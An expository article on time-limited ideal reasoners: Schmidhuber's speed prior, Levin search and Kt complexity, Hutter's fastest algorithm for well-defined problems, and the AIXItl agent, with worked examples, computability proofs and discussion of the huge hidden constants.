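# The speed prior, Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXItl: ideal reasoners with limited running time

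## Background: predicting with every possible program, and how Levin search divides time among them

The speed prior, Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXItl are three mathematical descriptions of ideal reasoning that take running time into account. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter proposed them between about 2000 and 2002, when both worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. They started from a method that doesn't limit running time, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It predicts any sequence of data by considering every possible computer program and giving short programs more weight. In 2000 Hutter extended this method to AIXI, an agent that chooses actions as well as making predictions. No computer can run either Solomonoff's method or AIXI. Schmidhuber's speed prior changes the weights so that slow programs get less weight, while Hutter's two algorithms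 select programs by proving things about them. The speed prior and the fastest algorithm also build on a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, now usually called Levin search.

### The universal prior

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when its input begins with a description of that computer. Its programs are strings of bits, and l(p) is the length of program p in bits. The theory uses a prefix-free code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends without an end marker. The four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. For any prefix-free code, the numbers 2^−l(p) add up to at most 1 (in this example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1). This is the Kraft inequality. It is plausible because 2^−l(p) is the chance that a sequence of fair coin flips begins with p, and no sequence can begin with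 two different programs.

Solomonoff's universal prior M uses the same coin. M(x) is the probability that the universal machine prints something beginning with the string x when its input consists of fair coin flips. In the notation of Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, slightly adapted:

M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

Strictly, the sum covers only minimal programs, which have no bits beyond those the machine needed to print x. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Running time has no effect, so two programs of the same length count the same even if one prints x in a second and the other takes longer than the age of the universe.

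The predicted probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs whose output contradicts the data are excluded, and the rest contribute in proportion to their weights. Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution μ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared errors of M's predictions, summed over the infinite future, then stay below a finite bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for μ. So the predictions converge on the true probabilities, and sooner when μ is simple.

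What counts as "simple" depends on the choice of universal machine. Another machine gives another M, and although the two differ by at most a constant factor, that constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for any one finite sequence, a suitable choice of two machines can give the ratio between the two probabilities any value. Everything below therefore assumes one fixed machine.

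### From prediction to action: AIXI

AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that take actions as input and print observations and rewards, and each program q gets the weight 2^−l(q). Each time it chooses an action, AIXI keeps only the programs that would have returned exactly what the agent has received so far, given its actions. It then considers every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions in response to whatever the environment returns, and calculates the total reward that policy would collect from each remaining program. It averages these totals by weight, finds the policy with the highest average, and takes that policy's next action.

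Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The definition of AIXI assumes only one thing about the environment, that some computable process generates it.

### Why neither can be computed

We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−l(p) to a running total whenever some program p prints x. The total never decreases and it approaches M(x), but we can't tell how much is still to be added. A program that has printed half of x and then stopped printing may later print the rest or may loop forever, and Turing's halting problem rules out any general method for telling which. Prediction is harder still because it needs the ratio of two such totals. This ratio can rise or fall as the computation continues, so a later estimate need not be better than an earlier one. M's predictions are therefore only limit computable, meaning that some program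 produces a series of guesses that settles on the right value, but the program never indicates that it has got there.

Sterkenburg gives a short argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. The argument also applies to approximating M and stopping after a while, if a computable rule decides when to stop, because the result is a computable predictor. Any computable substitute for M must therefore fail on some computable patterns. One can read the speed prior as a proposal to give up the patterns that take too long to compute.

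*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the corresponding argument for AIXI, using an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, and AIXI would include it among its hypotheses with some fixed weight w. AIXI would receive no reward in it, so its expected reward would eventually fall below w. But the environment would still be consistent with everything that had happened, so deviating would have an expected reward of at least w. AIXI would then be passing over a better action, which contradicts its definition.

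Leike and Hutter then ask for less. An ideal that is at least limit computable could still guide practical work, they argue, since an ordinary computer can approach it. AIXI in its standard form, with an infinite future, does not meet even this standard (their proof covers particular choices of the universal machine, not all of them). There are two obstacles:

- Two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. Choosing between them is easy, but establishing that they are tied is not.
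- Some environment programs stop printing at some point, as if the world had ended, and the standard definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Take an environment where one action pays 1 and then everything ends, while the other pays a tiny amount once and the world continues with no further reward. An agent that optimizes by the standard definition takes the tiny amount.

Both problems can be fixed if the agent accepts an action whose value is within some small ε of the best, and counts each reward as it arrives, whether or not the world continues. A nearly optimal AIXI is then limit computable. This is still much weaker than having an algorithm, because the agent can never tell whether its current choice is a good one.

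### Levin search

A more modest goal is to find, as fast as possible, a single program that solves the problem at hand. This search also matters for prediction. Li (2026), in *From Levin’s Universal Search to Policy-Guided Tree Search*, reports a remark by Levin that Solomonoff's predictions depend on finding short, fast programs for the data, and that finding them seems to be a hard search problem in itself.

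The method dates from Levin's two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), which also contains his independent discovery of NP-completeness. The paper deals with problems of the form "given x, find a y that stands in a certain relation to x", where checking a proposed y is quick even if finding one is not. Examples are searching for a proof of limited length and matching up two graphs. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of x, but he gave neither a proof nor the algorithm. Russian papers of the time were famous for leaving proofs out, according to Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024).

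The algorithm is simple. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it as running all programs in parallel and giving each program p the fraction 2^−l(p) of the available time. On an ordinary computer, which does one thing after another, the search proceeds in phases:

1. Begin with phase i = 1.
2. Run every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−l(p)) steps.
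3. Whenever a program prints an answer, check it. If the answer is right, stop.
4. If no program has succeeded, raise i by one and start all the programs again from the beginning.

Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, by the Kraft inequality. Each new phase restarts every program with twice its previous allowance. Restarting at most doubles the total running time, because all earlier phases together take no longer than the current one.

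Levin search needs the check in step 3 because far more programs print wrong output than print solutions, and many of them print it at once. Without the check, the search would stop at the first wrong output. For the same reason, a program's running time has to include the time for checking. The need for a check also limits Levin search to problems whose solutions can be checked. Hutter names reinforcement learning, the problem that AIXI addresses, as one that does not fit this form, and his own algorithms use proofs instead of checks.

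How long does the search take? If p finds a solution, and running p plus checking its answer takes T steps, then the parallel version of the search takes at most

2^l(p) · T

steps, since p receives one step in every 2^l(p). (Working in phases costs at most another factor of 4.) This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest one, which nobody needs to know in advance. And the factor 2^l(p) does not depend on x, so it stays the same however large the instances get. It even covers rival search methods. A cleverer search is also a program, so it is already on the list and gets its share of the time, and Levin search can be slower than it by a constant factor at most.

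The constant, though, is enormous. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* quotes Levin as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." For a program of 100 bits, about the length of thirteen characters of text, the factor is roughly 10^30. If that program runs in a microsecond, Levin search is guaranteed to finish only within about 40 million billion years.

### Kt cost, and two programs for one string

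Levin search trades length against time at a definite rate. One more bit of length halves a program's share, which has the same effect as doubling its running time. Kt cost expresses this in a single number. For a program p that takes t(p,x) steps to output the string x,

Kt cost = l(p) + log₂ t(p,x),

and the Kt complexity of x is the lowest Kt cost of any program that outputs it. The idea comes from Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, who used natural logarithms and noted that going through candidates in order of increasing Kt, and not of increasing length, gives a search that is fastest up to a constant factor. Unlike the length of the shortest program for x, its Kt complexity is computable. Some program simply contains x and prints it, so the search is bound to reach x eventually, and only finitely many programs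 can have reached it by then.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that phase i of the search finishes exactly those programs p for which l(p) + log₂ t(p,x), the quantity that Kt minimizes, is at most i. In phase i, program p gets 2^(i−l(p)) steps, so it finishes if and only if t(p,x) ≤ 2^(i−l(p)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives l(p) + log₂ t(p,x) ≤ i.

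For example, two programs might output the same string. Program A has 10 bits and needs 2^24 steps (almost 17 million), while program B has 25 bits but needs only 2^5 steps (32). Ignoring checking time, which would be the same for both because their outputs are identical, A's Kt value is 10 + 24 = 34 and B's is 25 + 5 = 30.

| Phase | Steps for A (needs 2^24) | Steps for B (needs 2^5) |
|---|---|---|
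| 10 | 1 | none: B is too long |
| 25 | 2^15 | 1 |
| 29 | 2^19 | 2^4 |
| 30 | 2^20 | 2^5: B finishes |
| 34 | 2^24: A finishes | 2^9 |

A starts fifteen phases before B and gets far more time than B in every phase. In phase 30, A gets about a million steps, a sixteenth of what it needs, while B gets the 32 steps it needs, so the search finds B first. The universal prior M ranks A above B instead. A's weight is 2^−10 and B's is 2^−25, so A counts 32,768 times as much, and its running time of 17 million steps makes no difference. The search can take up to about two billion steps to reach B, even though B itself runs for only 32.

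Practical versions of Levin search all try to reduce the 2^l(p) slowdown. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, from 2002, spends half its time on programs that begin with its most recent successful program. After practice on a simpler task, it took a few days on a personal computer to find a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for up to 30 disks, where the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. More recent methods that Li surveys search through sequences of actions instead of programs and use a learned policy's probabilities in place of 2^−l(p). They solve puzzles such as Sokoban and Rubik's Cube.

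## The speed prior: giving less weight to slow computations

Levin search reaches program B before program A because it penalizes running time, whereas M ignores running time and ranks A above B. Schmidhuber wanted a prior that also gives less weight to slow computations. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a report from 2000, he postulated that the total prior probability of all strings that the most efficient way of computing everything cannot produce within time t should be inversely proportional to t. All the strings that need more than a million steps would then together get about a thousandth of the probability of all those that need more than a thousand. He presented the resulting prior to learning theorists in *The Speed Prior* (2002).

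He objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, just because their programs are short. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he argues from everyday experience that a computer produces most of its data within microseconds, some in seconds, a few files in hours and very few in days.

### A programmer with limited resources

Schmidhuber's 2000 report is largely about physics. He assumes that some program computes the entire history of our universe, and he imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs that program along with all the others. He argues that even this programmer has limited resources and would pick the fastest way of computing all universes at once. An observer inside one of them can't tell how far the computation has got, but should consider a stage less likely the more computing time it takes to reach. If the probability is inversely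 proportional to that time, the postulate follows. This argument gives a reason to penalize running time, but hardly a reason to choose that exact rate, since a programmer with limited resources might just as well follow 1/t².

Schmidhuber's assumption is stronger than Solomonoff's. Solomonoff assumes only that the probabilities are computable, so the data may contain true randomness, while Schmidhuber assumes that a deterministic program outputs the data. He therefore predicts that a short, fast pseudorandom generator determines the moment of a neutron's beta decay, which physicists regard as random, and that a search might find a common pattern in the decays of widely separated neutrons. Finding the generator would confirm the prediction, but Schmidhuber (2003) concedes in *The New AI* that failing to find it, for however long, would not refute the idea. In the same paper, he predicts that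 large-scale quantum computation will not work well because it would need too many computational resources.

### From FAST to a prior

Schmidhuber's most efficient way of computing everything is an algorithm called FAST. In each phase, FAST runs the same programs as Levin search for the same number of steps, but it writes down whatever they print without checking whether it is a solution, and no output makes it stop.

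Like Levin search, FAST takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for any given output. For example, it produces a string of n ones in a number of steps proportional to n, whereas an algorithm that lists all strings in order of length has to write about 2^n other strings first.

Each phase costs about twice as much as the one before, so the postulate requires each phase to have half the probability of the one before. That gives the original speed prior:

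S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−i · S_i(x), summed over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here S_i(x) is the sum of 2^−l(p) over all programs p that print something starting with x in phase i, so S_i is M with a time limit. A string that first appears after phase k gets no probability from the first k phases, and the later phases have a combined probability of 2^−k. By the end of phase k, FAST has run for on the order of 2^k steps, so the prior satisfies the postulate up to a constant factor.

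Schmidhuber also gives an algorithm, GUESS, that draws strings at random from this prior:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that took i tosses, set the time limit t to 2^i.
2. Run the universal machine step by step, and stop once the number of steps exceeds t.
3. Whenever the machine asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve t.

The first instruction selects phase i with probability 2^−i. Reading a program of l bits halves the limit l times, which leaves the program 2^(i−l) steps, the same as its allowance in FAST. Program B has 25 bits and needs 32 steps, so it can finish only if i is at least 30, which has probability 2^−29. The coin must also produce B's 25 bits, so GUESS runs B to the end with probability 2^−29 · 2^−25 = 2^−54. Program A has 10 bits and needs 2^24 steps, so i must be at least 34, and GUESS runs A to the end with probability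 2^−33 · 2^−10 = 2^−43.

GUESS stops with probability 1, but its average running time is infinite. Each phase is half as likely as the one before and can take twice as long, so each of the infinitely many phases adds a similar amount to the average.

### Slow programs lose their influence

Schmidhuber's main theorem about the prior assumes that some program prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, and that g(n) grows faster than f(n). Then, as n grows, the programs that need more than g(n) steps to print these bits contribute negligibly to S_Fast compared with those that need at most f(n).

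A program that needs g(n) steps cannot finish before phase log₂ g(n), and the phases from there on have a combined probability of about 2/g(n). The slow programs together therefore contribute at most about 2/g(n), however many there are. The known fast program alone contributes at least c/f(n), where c depends on its length but not on n. So the ratio is at most a constant times f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero.

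If the fast program takes n² steps and the slow ones take n³, the bound shrinks like 1/n. But for a fast program of 20 bits, c is about 2^−40, so the bound is uninformative until the data reach about a trillion bits. M has no such bound, because a slow program that continues to fit the data keeps its weight of 2^−l(p) forever. For long sequences, Schmidhuber recommends predicting the continuation that gives the whole string the lowest Kt complexity.

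This neglect of slow programs is a drawback when one wants to know whether more computation would help. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, consider a learner that has found shorter and shorter descriptions of some data as it spent more computing time, and has then stopped improving. If the data come from M, the chance of further improvement falls exponentially with the length of the standstill. If they come from the speed prior, the chance is close to zero from the outset, since any shorter description still to be found would take a very long time to run. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that this result is partly an artefact of their time scale, which involves running times that grow faster than any computable function. The drop is milder with realistic running times.

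### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber defined his prior through phases, which makes it hard to see how much weight any one program gets. Filan and colleagues worked this out. A program p that takes t steps first finishes in the phase i that is roughly l(p) + log₂ t. That phase has probability 2^−i, or about 2^−l(p)/t, and within it the program has weight 2^−l(p). The product is 2^−2l(p)/t. Later phases count the program again with half the weight, then a quarter and so on, which only doubles the total. Up to a constant factor, then,

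S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−2l(p) / t(p,x), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The prior penalizes length twice, because a long program gets a smaller share of the time and is also less likely to come up in the coin tosses. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that penalizes length once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−l(p) / t(p,x), summed over the same programs.

S_Kt is the sum over programs of 2 to the power of minus the Kt cost. It also obeys the postulate, by nearly the same proof. Any program that needs more than t steps has a weight below 2^−l(p)/t, and by the Kraft inequality these weights add up to at most 1/t.

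The difference between the two matters a good deal, as programs A and B show:

| Prior | Weight of A (10 bits, 2^24 steps) | Weight of B (25 bits, 2^5 steps) | Which counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^−10 | 2^−25 | A, by a factor of 2^15 (32,768) |
| S_Kt | 2^−34 | 2^−30 | B, by a factor of 2^4 (16) |
| S_Fast | 2^−44 | 2^−55 | A, by a factor of 2^11 (2,048) |

Schmidhuber's own speed prior, S_Fast, gives more weight to the slow program A than to B, even though FAST finishes B four phases earlier. Under S_Fast, one extra bit of length lowers a program's weight as much as a fourfold increase in running time. B is 15 bits longer than A, so it would have to be more than 2^30 times faster to get more weight, and it is only 2^19 times faster. Under S_Kt, a factor of more than 2^15 is enough, so B gets more weight than A. The claim that "the speed prior" favours fast programs over short ones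 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which speed prior.

### How well they predict

For fourteen years after the 2002 paper, the only guarantee for predictions based on S_Fast covered data that themselves come from a prior much like it. Filan and colleagues proved more general ones. They consider a random source μ that is estimable in polynomial time, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. At each step the predictor suffers a loss between 0 and 1, depending on its guess and the actual bit. If L is the expected loss over n steps of an ideal predictor that knows μ, then the expected extra loss from using S_Kt is at most

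2D + 2√(L · D), where D is of order log n.

L cannot exceed n, so the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n), and its average per step goes to zero. If the source is deterministic, a predictor that knows the source loses nothing, so L = 0 and the S_Kt predictor makes on the order of log n errors.

D measures how far S_Kt(x) falls short of the true probability μ(x). To bound D, the proof assigns each string x an interval of width μ(x) between 0 and 1, and uses the bits of a program to specify a point in that interval. A program for x then needs about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits and polynomial time. So S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n, and D is at most the logarithm of that polynomial, which is of order log n.

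The double penalty on length replaces μ(x) with its square in the guarantee for S_Fast. For deterministic sequences, μ(x) and its square are both 1, so S_Fast also makes only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time. For n tosses of a fair coin, however, μ(x) is 2^−n and the guarantee drops to about 2^−2n. This is smaller than μ(x) by a factor of about 2^n, which makes the resulting error bound so loose that even a predictor that errs at every step would satisfy it.

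The proof fails here, but the predictions may still be good. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds for S_Fast on random sources, but they left the question open, and no later paper up to late 2026 appears to have settled it. A rough calculation suggests that S_Fast might be overconfident about noise. If it behaved like the square of μ, then for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it would give heads a weight of 0.81 and tails a weight of 0.01, which makes the probability of heads nearly 99%.

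None of this has to worry Schmidhuber, who holds that all data are ultimately deterministic. But S_Kt is the safer choice for someone who has to predict noisy measurements without first finding the generator behind them.

### What they cost to compute

Both priors are computable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate them to any chosen relative accuracy. Filan and colleagues analyse an algorithm that runs the phases of FAST, adds up the contributions to x, and stops when the remaining contributions are too small to push the estimate outside that accuracy.

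For S_Fast, everything after phase k adds up to at most 2^−k. For a string x of n bits, S_Fast(x) is never much below 2^−2n, so somewhat more than 2n phases are enough to approximate it. The time is exponential in n. For 20 bits, it is about 2^40 steps, or a trillion, ignoring smaller factors. S_Kt takes much longer to approximate because it gives more weight to long programs, which are so numerous that they might still contribute about 2/k after k phases. The algorithm can therefore need more than 2^n phases, each twice as long as the last, which makes the time doubly exponential. For 20 bits, this means over a million phases, and the final one takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

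Prediction takes less time when the data are predictable. If some program prints a sequence in polynomial time, predicting its next bit takes polynomial time with S_Fast and exponential time with S_Kt. For example, if printing n bits takes n² steps, the time bound for S_Fast is of order n⁶ log n. S_Kt has the better guarantee on random sources but takes far longer to compute.

Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, tried a cruder version of S_Fast. For a string of n bits, it includes only programs of exactly n bits and stops after n² phases. The result is not guaranteed to be close to the full prior. Computing this version takes on the order of n⁴ · 2^n steps on an ordinary computer. If Schmidhuber is wrong that large-scale quantum computation won't work well, a quantum computer would reduce this to n⁴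 · 2^(n/2), which is still exponential.

Schmidhuber proposed replacing M with S_Fast in AIXI and called the resulting agent AIS. Catt and Hutter estimate how much computation such an agent would need using their cruder prior. One factor in their estimate is 2^(nm), where m is the number of cycles the agent plans ahead and n is the number of bits per observation. With ten cycles and eight bits, this factor is about 10^24.

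### Why no fast predictor learns every fast sequence

Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute S_Kt or S_Fast in polynomial time. They adapt Putnam's argument by replacing "computable" with "computable in polynomial time". Given any polynomial-time predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one that the predictor considers less likely (or, in a tie, the one it would not have guessed). Each bit takes one run of the predictor, so a program can print the first n bits in polynomial time, but the predictor gets all n of them wrong. Therefore no polynomial-time predictor can make only logarithmically many errors on every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. S_Kt and S_Fast do achieve this, as do good approximations to them, so none of them can be computed in polynomial time.

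The argument applies to any predictor with this ability, whatever prior it uses. One way to avoid the problem is to fix the time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues point to a 1989 predictor by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and learns sources within one chosen polynomial limit, but it can fail on sources that need a polynomial limit of higher degree. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes another approach, which makes efficient prediction possible if one can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time.

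The same boundary appears far above polynomial time. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) builds a computable predictor whose long-run average error on any sequence is no worse than that of any primitive recursive predictor. (Primitive recursive programs use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin.) The paper also proves that no predictor with this property can itself be primitive recursive.

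Shane Legg, another IDSIA researcher, used the same construction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) to draw a conclusion about the length of predictors. The program for the adversarial sequence consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore have about n bits itself, however much time it gets. S_Fast can be described in a few lines without contradicting this result, because it does not learn every sequence with a short program. It learns polynomial-time sequences whose programs are arbitrarily long, but not the adversarial sequence against it, which has a short program that takes exponential time. Legg notes that his result also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a predicted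 bit takes almost no extra computation. By such a measure, a computable predictor that learns a wide range of sequences has to be long, slow or both.

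## Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXItl: selecting programs by proof

The speed prior gives slow programs less weight. Hutter's two algorithms instead search for proofs about programs and use only programs that have a suitable proof. In the fastest algorithm, the proof shows that a program is correct and gives an upper bound on its running time. In AIXItl, the proof shows that a policy never overstates its expected reward.

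### The fastest algorithm

Levin search has to check every answer, because it runs programs about which it knows nothing. Hutter replaced the check with a proof. The user supplies a program p* that gives the right answer for every input x but may be very slow. (A formal specification of the right answers will also do.) Three processes then run side by side:

- **Process A** gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in some formal system, in order of length. Some of them prove that a program p gives the same output as p* for every input and never takes more than t_p(x) steps. Process A puts each such p on a list, together with t_p, a program that calculates the time bound.
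- **Process B** gets another 10%. It calculates t_p(x) for the current input and every pair on the list, giving each pair the fraction 2^−(l(p)+l(t_p)) of its time, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
- **Process C** gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time with whichever program has the lowest bound by then. As soon as a program finishes, C prints its output and everything stops.

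Hutter proved that for every program p with such a proof,

total time ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_{t_p}(x) + c_p,

where time_{t_p}(x) is the number of steps needed to calculate the bound t_p(x), and the constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p or its proof in advance.

The factor 5 comes from process C. The run in which p finishes may be up to twice as long as necessary, and all the earlier runs together take about the same time as that run, so C uses at most 4·t_p(x) steps. Since C gets only 80% of the time, the total is at most 5·t_p(x). The second term covers the time B needs to calculate the bound, and the third covers the time A needs to reach the proof.

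Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes c·n^2.81 steps for some constant c. Calculating either bound takes very little time. If the user supplies only the standard method, Hutter's fastest algorithm still needs at most about 5c·n^2.81 steps for large n. If some program needs only d·n² log n steps, and a proof of this exists, Hutter's algorithm needs at most about 5d·n² log n, even if nobody discovers that program. Levin search is poorly suited to this problem because it would have to check every proposed product, and as far as Hutter knew, checking a product took about as long as calculating one.

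### Blum's speed-up theorem

A theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967 seems to rule out any fastest algorithm. Blum showed that for some problems, given any program that solves the problem, there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, and so on without end.

Hutter's result is compatible with Blum's because it covers only programs with a provable time bound and a proof of correctness. Suppose we use Hutter's algorithm on one of Blum's problems. By Blum's theorem, some rival program is, say, a thousand times faster on all large inputs. If there were a proof that the rival is correct and meets a tight time bound that is quick to calculate, Hutter's algorithm would be only about five times slower than the rival. So there can be no such proof, and process A never puts the rival on its list with a useful bound.

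The fastest algorithm can't appear on its own list either, as the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. The algorithm gives right answers only if the formal system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that wrong programs are right. A proof within the system that the algorithm is correct would therefore prove the system's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, so Hutter's argument for correctness has to be made outside the system.

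Hutter also concluded that, for large inputs, a program can be almost as short as possible and almost as fast as possible. His algorithm can be given, in place of p*, the shortest program that provably computes the same function, however slow that program is. The resulting algorithm is only a fixed number of bits longer than this shortest program and obeys the same kind of time bound. The trade-off between programs A and B in the earlier example remains, because they print a single string and the constants would outweigh any gain.

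### What the constants hide

The constant d_p is 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)), so it doubles with every extra bit in the program or its time bound. The other constant, c_p, is 80 · 2^L for a proof of L bits, multiplied by a factor of order L² for the time needed to check each proof. If the program and its time bound have 100 bits in total, d_p is about 5 × 10^31. A 1,000-bit proof makes c_p larger than 10^302, even without the factor for checking each proof. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps. A 1,000-bit proof is only about 125 characters of text, and it has to state the program and its time bound as well as prove that they are correct.

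For a 100-bit program, Levin search can be about 10^30 times slower than the program on every input. Hutter's fastest algorithm is eventually only about five times slower, but it may first take more than 10^302 steps to find the proof. So where Levin search applies, it has the better guarantee unless the program runs for more than about 10^272 steps. Process A does not depend on x, so one proof search is enough for many inputs, but this hardly helps because even one search would take too long to finish.

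The factor of 5 also requires a time bound that is quick to calculate. Hutter knew of no good bound of this kind for some programs, such as those that solve the travelling salesman problem exactly. One can always use the running time itself as the bound, but calculating it means running the program. The factor then rises from 5 to 5 + d_p, which brings back a huge multiplicative constant without removing the additive one.

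Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims to remove the additive constant. His time bound is proportional to t_p(x) times the square of the proof's length. But his algorithm also goes through proofs in order of length, and it takes on the order of 2^1000 steps to reach a 1,000-bit proof. His analysis leaves this time out, so the bound fails for any input that p solves quickly.

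### AIXItl

Hutter had used proofs to select policies two years earlier, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000). He wanted a computable agent at least as good as any policy that has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per cycle. There are only about 2^l such policies, so a computer could run them all in every cycle. But it is hard to tell which of them suggests the best action, because the expected reward that AIXI maximizes is not computable.

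In his solution, each policy outputs an action and an estimate of its expected future reward. A policy is a valid approximation if this estimate never exceeds its true expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights for all environment programs. Such policies exist because one can approximate the expected reward from below. Rewards in Hutter's setting are never negative, so a policy can run some environment programs for a limited time and output the sum of the weighted rewards it finds. It can also output 0 whenever it can't justify a higher estimate.

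AIXItl has a third limit, l_P, on the length of proofs. It begins with a set-up phase:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof that some policy is a valid approximation. Keep the policies that have such a proof.
2. Discard all policies longer than l bits.
3. Change the remaining policies so that any that fails to answer within t steps in some cycle claims 0 and takes an arbitrary action in that cycle.

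In every cycle, AIXItl then runs all the remaining policies on the history so far and takes the action of the one with the highest claimed value. Suppose the claimed values of two policies are 5 and 7, and a third policy would obtain 20 but the highest claim that can be justified for it is 0. AIXItl follows the policy with the claimed value of 7.

Hutter's optimality theorem states that in every cycle, whatever has happened before, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any policy that stays within the limits l and t and has a proof of at most l_P bits. He concludes that if the problem of AI has a computable solution, then AIXItl is, roughly speaking, such a solution.

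That conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which compares the rewards that policies claim, not the rewards they obtain. AIXItl may not even obtain the reward it claims, because it can change policies from one cycle to the next. Suppose a policy correctly claims a reward of 7 but in the next cycle can justify claiming only 3, although it would still obtain 7. If another policy then claims 4, AIXItl switches to it and may obtain only 4.

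Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, and the set-up takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps. With policies of up to l = 100 bits and t = 10^9 steps each, a cycle takes about 10^39 steps. With proofs of l_P = 1,000 bits, the set-up takes about 10^307 steps.

Hutter lists several limitations besides the computation time. The most serious is that AIXItl ignores policies that choose excellent actions quickly but need far too long to establish a high lower bound on their reward. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a policy can find good actions without any justification, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into the required bound. For example, a chess program may choose a move through sound analysis and still be unable to prove anything about its expected reward across all computable environments. Other policies may be valid approximations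 but have no proof of it, or only a proof longer than l_P.

Switching also causes trouble when a policy has to continue a plan that another one began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game partway through, which is usually much harder than starting the next game in their place.

### Limits on policies, not on environments

In Hutter's definition of AIXItl, the time limit t and length limit l apply to the candidate policies. A policy must not overstate its expected reward, which still includes every environment program q with weight 2^−l(q), however long or slow q is. Many descriptions mistakenly apply the limits to models of the environment, including those in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) and on the forum LessWrong, which describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t.

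Hutter did consider limiting the environments, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes. His notation may have added to the confusion. The symbol in his 2000 report for the agent that selects policies by proof is almost the same as the one in his 2003 text for an agent that considers only environments of at most l bits and t steps.

The second agent plans by brute force, going through every sequence of actions and observations up to its planning horizon. With ten possible actions, ten possible observations and a horizon of ten cycles, this multiplies the computation by 10^20. Hutter could guarantee only that such an agent does at least as well as agents that plan by brute force with a single environment model of limited size. In chess, this means matching a player that examines every line of play without shortcuts, which is very weak when given a reasonable amount of time. Good chess programs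 take shortcuts and reuse earlier work. AIXItl's candidates can do both, because AIXItl limits the policies but not how they reach their decisions. Hutter considered time-limited priors suitable for predicting sequences, which requires no planning.

AIXItl therefore has a hard time limit and no speed prior. A policy that takes exactly t steps is not penalized, while one that takes t + 1 has its claim set to 0. An environment's running time does not affect its weight, whereas Schmidhuber's agent AIS applies the speed prior to environments.

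A policy with little time can still take slow environments into account by proving facts about them. Suppose the earlier programs A (10 bits, 2^24 steps) and B (25 bits, 32 steps) described the same environment. A policy that has a proof that their outputs are identical could run B and weight the rewards by A's 2^−10. Under S_Kt, A's weight would be only 2^−34. Hutter notes that short, slow programs contribute most of the expected reward, and that proofs let a policy include them without running them.

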